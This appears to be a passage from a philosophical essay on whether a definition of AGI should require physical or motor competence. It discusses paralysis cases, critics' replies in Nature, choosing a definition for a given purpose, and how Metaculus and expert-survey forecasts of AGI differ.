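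A brain in a vat is a better example because it has no working limbs. But it still has the parts that control movement, and presumably could use them again if somebody connected it to a body. The case therefore supports the view that intelligence doesn't require a body, but is less helpful on whether it requires the ability to control one.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table that people have filled in beforehand. He argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, however sensible its answers were. The machine is impossible to build, but if Block is right, a system could answer every question correctly without being intelligent. Giving the machine a body wouldn't avoid this problem, since a similar table could list its movements.

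#### Hawking had a body

Philosophers and other readers discussed the argument in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. One commenter, Will Conner, objects that Hawking was an embodied human being who acted on his own initiative with the help of technology. Nurses, students and assistants also did physical things for him. He could see, hear, and feel hunger and pain, and he had learned to walk and write before he became ill.

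The objection is correct that Hawking's case can't show that a system with no body could be intelligent, or that intelligence can develop without one. But Chen and colleagues' conclusion is about motor abilities, and a person whose intelligence survived the loss of most movement is enough to support it. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy are better evidence than Hawking, because they have been unable to move freely since infancy and still score normally on intelligence tests.

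Hawking's ability to act through other people is also a weaker objection than it seems, because language models can ask people for help too, and some now have money to hire them. If such help is enough to give Hawking the physical competence that a definition requires, it should do the same for a model with willing helpers. If it isn't enough, the definition excludes Hawking, which hardly anyone would accept.

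Conner also suggests that people who say a general intelligence needs a body really mean that it must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. This requirement is more plausible, but a program that runs code, reads the error message and tries again can meet it.

#### From "intelligent" to "generally intelligent"

Conner also objects that people might call the alien and the brain in a vat intelligent without calling them *generally* intelligent. A chess program, for example, can be intelligent in only a narrow sense.

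Chen and colleagues could repair this by describing the alien more fully. Suppose it discusses geometry, jokes, law and the care of its offspring equally well, and quickly picks up a card game that the listeners have just invented. Most people would then call it generally intelligent. The repair works for every ability that the alien can show over the radio, but tying a knot isn't one of them, so anyone who thinks tying knots is part of general intelligence will be unmoved. The argument therefore shows how people ordinarily use the term, but it can't persuade someone who wants to use it differently.

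*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the same article, identifies another slip, from "general intelligence" to "AGI". "AGI" has become associated with superintelligence and science-fiction robots, though Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from superintelligence. The post describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so it answers the question in their title yes in one sense and no in another. That seems right, and physical skill is a good example of an ability that can be separated from the others.

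#### Is motor control a cognitive ability?

The philosopher Daniel Story raises the hardest objection to answer. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do. If controlling one's movements is one of those tasks, a system that can't do it lacks part of general intelligence by their own definition, and saying so isn't bias.

Story offered this as a quick reaction in a blog comment, but Burnell and colleagues' published framework supports it by listing motor control as part of a cognitive faculty. That classification makes sense because catching a cup requires the brain to predict where the cup will be, choose a grip and correct the movement on the way.

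Chen and colleagues could reply that their definition requires only *almost* all cognitive tasks, so a system could lack motor control and still qualify. This reply works if motor control counts as one ability among many, as it does in Burnell and colleagues' list. It works less well if every physical skill counts as a separate task, since people have thousands of them.

The better reply is to separate the ability to control a body from having one. In 2012 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues described a woman who had been unable to use her arms or legs for almost 15 years. She used an implant in the part of her brain that controls movement to steer a robot arm, pick up a bottle of coffee and drink from it. She had kept much of her ability to direct a reach, even though her own arms couldn't carry it out. If a definition counts this ability rather than working arms, people with paralysis don't become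 less intelligent under it, and neither does a model merely because it has no robot.

Accepting this reply means giving up part of Chen and colleagues' conclusion, because a model would then have to show that it can control a body when given one. Evaluators can test that by having a model and a person control the same robot, as in the butter-delivery test. Burnell and colleagues' rule that people and systems should do each task under the same conditions also supports this approach. When Chen and colleagues wrote, the published results of such tests were poor. GPT-6 Astra has since controlled several kinds of robot, so a model without a body can no longer be assumed unable to use one. But Astra's trouble with delicate and long tasks suggests that it would still score well below the median adult.

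#### The replies in *Nature*

*Nature* published at least two responses to Chen and colleagues, and neither discusses embodiment. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. High scores on fixed tests don't establish such competence, because developers can train a system for the test, and it may then fail when conditions change slightly.

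This criticism would apply equally to a robot that performs well only in its developers' own kitchen, so it doesn't imply that a system needs a robot. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues' definition with approval, and Gary Marcus co-wrote both papers. In 2022 Marcus had proposed five tests for AGI, including working as a competent cook in any kitchen. Morris and colleagues point out that this test requires a robot. Marcus has therefore supported definitions both with and without physical tasks, which is consistent if he meant them for different purposes.

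In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues judge humans and language models by their behaviour alone, as if both were black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, whereas engineers know that a language model has learned to predict text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism can explain the model's behaviour without assuming any intelligence, and that proof of AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

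That standard seems impossible to meet. Everything an engineered system does results from its mechanism, so no machine could qualify, with or without a body. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain why it can solve one problem and not another. Johnson reports that Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, says people have built these systems without understanding why they succeeded. And people would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists completely explained the human brain.

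### Choosing a definition for a purpose

People who study minds have good reason to leave physical equipment out of a definition of intelligence. A stroke that paralyses an arm causes a different kind of loss from one that destroys the ability to reason, and a psychologist wants to tell them apart. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition suits this purpose, apart from the doubt about whether controlling movement belongs to the mind. Researchers who study *human* minds may want physical tests as well, since, as Bakshi notes, several lines of evidence suggest that human concepts are built on sensing and moving.

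Leaving out physical tasks would be a serious mistake when forecasting labour. A system that does all desk work and nothing else can't replace a plumber, but it can still affect jobs that are partly physical. Suppose ten care-home managers each spend 70% of their time on paperwork and 30% walking round and helping residents. If software takes over the paperwork, three people could do the remaining work, provided the tasks can be separated and the homes don't use the spare time to give more care. Knowing whether a system is AGI would therefore be of little use to a forecaster, who needs to know which tasks it can do and how jobs combine them.

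Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and they don't offer their score as a direct predictor of automation. Chen and colleagues go further and object to business standards such as profitability, which they regard as possible results of general intelligence and not part of it. That is reasonable for a philosophical question, but we can infer little about anybody's job from their conclusion. OpenAI's definition is more useful for that purpose, though it doesn't specify how to count work. Morris and colleagues want definitions to concern what a system *could* do, because laws and social attitudes may keep people from using it. For physical work, a shortage of robots would be another such obstacle.

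To judge what a system can do in the world, a regulator or a cautious customer needs to know what equipment it controls, how reliably it uses that equipment, and whether it can get people to act for it. Neither kind of definition covers this. The desk expert meets most definitions of AGI even if it runs on an isolated computer and can't affect anything beyond its screen, while the household robot fails most of them even though it could start a fire.

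If people use "AGI" to mark the point at which AI becomes extremely dangerous, including physical skill in the definition could be harmful. Morris and colleagues list abilities that worry researchers, such as deceiving people, accumulating resources, outwitting humans in many fields and self-improvement. None of these requires a body. A government that waited for a robot to cook in unfamiliar kitchens before taking precautions might act long after a system had acquired all of them. If it relied only on cognitive scores, though, it could overlook a moderately intelligent machine that was physically powerful.

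One option is to use a separate term. *Physical AI* uses "Physical AGI" for a system that can act effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and can learn new skills as needed without engineers redesigning it for each task. The household robot would not qualify, because it has only one body and does one kind of work. A separate term lets people say that a system has one kind of generality and lacks the other. But it could also suggest that the two are unrelated, even though robots increasingly depend on the same models that do desk work.

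For most purposes, it seems best to measure physical competence and report it alongside the cognitive result, with a list of the equipment used, rather than make it a condition of AGI. This gives weight to Morris and colleagues' statement that physical ability adds generality, which their grid does not reflect. It also avoids implying that a model becomes more intelligent when someone connects it to a robot. The main drawback is that "AGI has arrived" could then be true while most physical work is still beyond any machine, so anyone announcing it should add that qualification.

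### Forecasts with and without robots

If robotics is the hardest part of general intelligence, forecasts should be later for definitions that include it. Metaculus forecasts fit this expectation. In late July 2026, the site's combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032, a little over four years later, for "general" AI, which must be able to assemble a model Ferrari.

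Robotics can't account for all of those four years, because the questions differ in other ways. The later one also has a harder Turing test, in which a system must pass as human for two hours with a judge who is looking for weaknesses. That is much harder than fooling people in a short chat, as GPT-4.5 did in a 2025 study that Johnson mentions. Judges in that study took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The later question also has its own exam and programming requirements, though current models can probably meet those. About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and about 1,900 the second, and they weren't necessarily the same people.

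Comparing Metaculus with the Forecasting Research Institute seems to reverse the pattern. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 2047. Those dates are 15 to 18 years later than Metaculus's date for "general" AI, although the institute's definition excludes most physical work.

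The institute's stricter definition probably explains much of this. It requires AGI to beat a top professional in every desk occupation, from tax law to air traffic control, whereas a system could pass Metaculus's handful of tests and still be useless at many jobs. Metaculus also counts AGI as having arrived once a system meets its criteria, while the institute asks when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, so the institute's answer also depends on how quickly experts change their minds. Finally, Metaculus lets anyone take part, which may attract people who expect AI to advance quickly.

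The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the date by which they think it more likely than not is after 2050. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two questions. The institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

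An older survey shows how much wording can matter when the physical content stays the same. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the rest the same about every *occupation*. Both questions included physical work. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks. A gap of four years between two differently worded questions is therefore weak evidence about robotics.

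A forecasting organisation could measure how physical tasks affect forecasts by randomly dividing a panel into two groups and including those tasks in only one group's definition. The rest of the definition, the threshold and the rule for deciding when a system has met it would be the same for both groups. Asking about two versions of the physical tasks would also help. In one, the system has to control a robot that a person can already operate successfully by remote control. In the other, it has to do the job with whatever robots are on sale at the time. A large difference between the two answers would mean that forecasters expect mechanical hands, rather than the software that controls them, to cause most of the delay.
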